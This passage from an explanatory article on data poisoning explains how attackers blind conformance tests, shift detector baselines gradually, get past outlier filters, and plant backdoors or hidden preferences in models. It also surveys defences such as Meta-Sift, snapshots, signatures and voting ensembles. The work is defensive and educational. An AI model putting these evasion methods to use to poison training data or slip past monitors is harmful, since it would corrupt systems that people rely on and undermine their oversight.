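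The attacker can exploit the defender's caution. Suppose 10% of honest transfers exceed 100 euros, but 35% of those in the attacker's batch do. The bank's reference data starts with 800 honest transfers, 80 of them above 100 euros. The attacker adds 200 transfers, all above 100 euros, so 280 of the 1,000 transfers (28%) now exceed 100 euros.

The bank knows 200 records are fake. If all the fakes are large, honest customers made 80 large transfers out of 800, or 10%. If all the fakes are small, honest customers made 280 out of 800, or 35%. Large transfers also make up 35% of the attacker's batch, so if the bank rejects it, the bank risks rejecting honest data.

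In general, the limit depends on the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. Here d is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Adding a fraction α of fakes and then removing a different fraction α can shift a distribution by at most α/(1 − α). Setting this equal to d gives the smallest α at which the defender can no longer tell the sources apart, which Barni and Tondi call the blinding corruption level:

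- **Added records:** α = d/(1 + d)
- **Replaced records:** α = d/2

With a d of 0.25, the attacker needs 20% of the reference data when adding records but only 12.5% when replacing them. In a set of 1,000 transfers, an attacker who replaces 125 small ones with large ones raises the share of large transfers from 10% to 22.5%. The bank has to consider that the attacker may instead have replaced 125 large transfers with small ones, in which case the honest share was 35%.

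The paper also gives an example with two sources, one producing a 1 in 30% of cases and the other in 70%, so d is 0.4. The formulas give 28.6% for added records and 20% for replaced ones. The paper prints 10% for replaced records, which contradicts its own formula.

Both levels reach 50% when the two sources have no values in common. Collecting more data doesn't help beyond the blinding level, and below it the attacker can still win by also altering the new sequence. If the attacker in the bank example adds only 10% fakes, they also have to change about 14% of the new transfers, compared with 25% when the reference data is clean.

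A batch is much easier to hide when only a small fraction of it is poison. If 5% of the new batch is poison and the rest is honest, d is at most 0.05. The attacker then needs to control at most 4.8% of the reference data by adding records, or 2.5% by replacing them.

### Shifting the baseline gradually

An attacker who couldn't alter the original reference data may still influence later versions of it. Honest behaviour changes over time, so many defenders update their reference data with batches that passed the test.

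Suppose the bank tests batches of 10,000 transfers and replaces its reference data with each batch it accepts. With samples of this size, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects gaps above about 1.9 percentage points. An attacker could raise the poison fraction by half a point with each batch. Each batch would then differ from the previous one by at most half a point under any key, so the test would reject it only slightly more often than an unpoisoned one. The tenth batch would contain 5% poison. Comparing it with the original reference data would almost certainly reveal the poison, but the bank no longer has that data.

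Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on network intrusion detectors long before anyone proposed keyed tests. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues used traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four main patterns in a week of traffic, then flagged traffic from the following week that didn't fit them.

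The attacker wanted to flood part of the network without raising an alarm. During the week before, they sent useless traffic along the same route, adding more whenever traffic was already above average. This made large swings look normal to the detector. It missed 4% of attacks without poisoning and 24% when the attacker had increased traffic on the affected links by 10%.

A slower attack, which Rubinstein and colleagues call the Boiling Frog strategy, worked better. After increasing traffic by 5% from week to week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection. Using more than four patterns did not protect the detector. The researchers went on to develop a defence for this type of detector in *Antidote* (2009).

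Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can move a baseline. Their detector accepts a record if it lies within a fixed radius of the average of past records, then updates the average. The best attack places every new record at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction the attacker wants to move the average. Each accepted record shifts the average that way, so the next one can be placed a little further out.

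How far an attacker can move the detector's average depends on how the detector treats old data. If each new record replaces an old one, the detector always averages n records, and i attack records move the average by i/n radii. If the detector keeps every record, i attack records move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of records at the start. The table shows the results for n = 1,000.

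| Distance to move the average | Attack records if old data drops out | Attack records if the detector keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | at least 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | at least 19,100 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | at least 147,400 |

Keeping all old data makes the attack much harder, but the detector then adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Kloft and Laskov tried other rules for dropping old data. Dropping a random record, which the attacker can't predict, still lets the attacker make the same average progress of i/n. Dropping the record most similar to the new one also failed to stop the attack in simulations, especially when records had many features.

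These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a fraction v, honest records keep pulling the average back. The average settles at a distance D where the two forces balance. The attacker's records lie at D + 1, honest records average 0, and so D = v(D + 1), which gives

D = v/(1 − v)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can therefore move the average by only 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. The proof assumes that the detector continues to accept all honest records. Kloft and Laskov also drop this assumption and study an operator who stops learning if false alarms become too frequent. They found that such limits greatly reduce the attacker's progress.

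Kloft and Laskov cite Kerckhoffs but go further, assuming that the attacker knows the trained detector as well as the method. They consider this realistic because anyone who can watch the same network traffic can train nearly the same detector. A defender whose reference data comes from public sources is in a similar position.

### Filters fitted to poisoned data

Some defenders have no separate reference data and look for outliers in the dataset they want to clean. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that work this way in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each filter learned what was normal from a mixture of clean and poisoned data, then removed the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

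One filter measured the distance from each record to its fifth-nearest neighbour and removed isolated records. The attacker got past it by placing many poisoned records close together, so that none was isolated. Koh and colleagues prove that for common linear classifiers with two classes, an attack is usually just as effective with only two distinct poisoned records, one for each class, repeated as needed. The attacker can add a little random noise to the copies so that a check for exact duplicates misses them.

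The best attack raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. It raised a film-review classifier's error rate from 12% to 29%.

But the contaminated filters explain only a small part of this damage. Koh and colleagues compared an attacker who planned for the poison's effect on the filter with one who ignored it. At 3% poison, planning for that effect added only a few percentage points to the spam classifier's error rate. Most of the poison would also have passed a filter fitted to clean data.

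Contamination of the reference data matters more when there is more poison. In an experiment with images of the digits 1 and 7 and 30% poison, an attack that ignored the poison's effect on the filter raised the error rate by 1.1 percentage points, while one that planned for it raised the rate by 7.5 points. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) used a stronger attack with the same images and share of poison. When the filter relied on averages from the poisoned data, the classifier's error rate reached 40%. With trusted averages, the calculated upper limit for any attack was 7%. That limit assumes that the training and test data are similar and that the filter removes little honest data.

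### Finding a clean subset

A defender with contaminated data could try to pick out a small clean part and use it as reference data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) first measured how clean that part has to be by adding a few poisoned records to the supposedly clean set used by five defences that need clean data.

| Defence | Poison in the clean set | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
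| Frequency Detector, which finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poison caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which recognises models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Successful attacks | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Successful attacks | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, which tolerates wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

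One poisoned image made the Frequency Detector far worse than random guessing, which would catch 50% of the poison. If 1% of a dataset is poison, a random sample of 100 images has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. A whole-dataset conformance test is less fragile, because poisoning 1% of the records changes any measured share by at most one percentage point.

Zeng and colleagues then asked people to find the poison. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each expert one of 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs. In each set, 10% of the photographs were poisoned, using a different attack for each set. The experts missed about 8% of the poison when the attack changed only labels, but over 86% when it changed only images, almost as much as they would have missed by guessing. They also flagged 9% of the clean photographs.

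Five automatic methods for finding outliers were unreliable too, and several did worse than random selection against some attacks. Against one attack, a method meant to select clean images chose only poisoned ones for the targeted class, whereas a random selection would have been 90% clean.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained on clean data predicts poisoned data badly. It works roughly as follows:

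1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one round.
2. Give each record a weight, and adjust the weights so that a model trained on the high-weight records makes large errors on the low-weight ones.
3. Repeat this with several random starts, and average the weights that slightly altered copies of each record receive.
4. Keep the records with the highest weights in each class.

The method only has to find a small clean subset, so it can discard many honest records. In tests on four datasets with 12 attack settings, it selected completely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. The other defences worked about as well with these subsets as with randomly chosen clean data.

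Meta-Sift also assumes that most of the data is clean. It may not work on poison that a model trained on clean data can easily predict, such as the ordinary-looking answers that Draganov and colleagues used in 2026 to pass on a hidden preference.

Their experiments show that even ideal reference data may not be enough. They tested a filter with two kinds of reference data: Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned. Even with the clean version, the best reference data a defender could expect, the filter missed nearly all the poison.

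### Snapshots, slices and vetted sources

The simplest protection against a shifting baseline is to keep an old snapshot of the reference data and never update it. This assumes that the defender took the snapshot before the attacker started, and that honest data hasn't changed much since.

The bank can't easily separate honest change from poison. If prices rise and the share of transfers above 100 euros goes from 10% to 12%, a test on 10,000 records would reject honest batches about half the time. The bank could tolerate differences of up to three percentage points from the snapshot, but an attacker could then use whatever part of that margin honest change leaves free. The bank could combine a strict test against recent data, which catches sudden changes, with a more tolerant test against the snapshot, which limits total drift.

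In 2008 Gabriela Cretu and colleagues proposed another method for intrusion detectors. The defender divides the training data into slices by time, trains a small detector on each slice, and lets the detectors vote on every record. This assumes that the attack affects only a minority of the slices. If an attacker poisons three days out of 30, the detectors from the other 27 days can outvote the affected ones. An attacker who adds a little poison every day contaminates all 30, so time slices don't stop the Boiling Frog strategy. Dividing the data at random, with or without a secret key, would be worse against the three-day attack because it could spread the poison across every slice.

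A defender can also take reference data only from vetted sources, or write it in-house. This assumes that the sources are honest and that nobody has tampered with their data. Checking the data's origin is more promising than checking its content, given how much poison Zeng and colleagues' experts missed. But clean data from a few trusted people may differ from honest data from strangers, which would cause false alarms. The number of records to vet also depends on how much poison the test must detect. A bank might manage to vet the 370 records needed to detect 10% poison, but probably not the 37,000 needed for 1%.

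### What a digital signature proves

Digital signatures satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle because nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key, even though the algorithm is public. The signer uses the private key to compute a short code from the data, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. If someone changes one transfer in the signed data from 25 to 26 euros, the check fails.

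However, a valid signature proves only that the data hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. If the bank signs its records after accepting the attacker's transfers of 130 and 140 euros, the signature is valid but the records are still poisoned. A supplier's signature proves who delivered a batch, but a dishonest supplier can sign poisoned data.

Signatures wouldn't have stopped the attacks on the network detectors either. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add new records but can't change existing ones, so checking signatures would reveal no tampering. Signatures are still useful for protecting a clean snapshot from later changes and for tracing poisoned batches to their supplier.

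### Training methods that need no secret

A defender without trustworthy reference data can instead train in a way that limits the effect of poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several such methods, including randomized smoothing and the ensembles of models that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020.

An ensemble can give a guarantee that requires neither a key nor clean data. The defender assigns each record to one of 100 slices using a fixed public rule that depends only on the record's content, trains a separate model on each slice, and takes a majority vote. Because a poisoned record enters only one slice, it can change at most one vote.

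Suppose 80 models classify a transfer as fraudulent and 20 as legitimate. The attacker has to change at least 30 votes to produce a tie, so fewer than 30 poisoned records can't change the result, even if the attacker knows the rule, the training code and all the other data. Unlike the protection from Cretu and colleagues' time slices, this guarantee also holds if the attacker adds the poison gradually, because only the total number of poisoned records matters.

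The guarantee requires more models as the number of poisoned records grows. Withstanding the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor would take at least 501 models, even if they would all agree without the poison. Each would train on about 0.2% of the data, so it would probably be much weaker than one model trained on everything.
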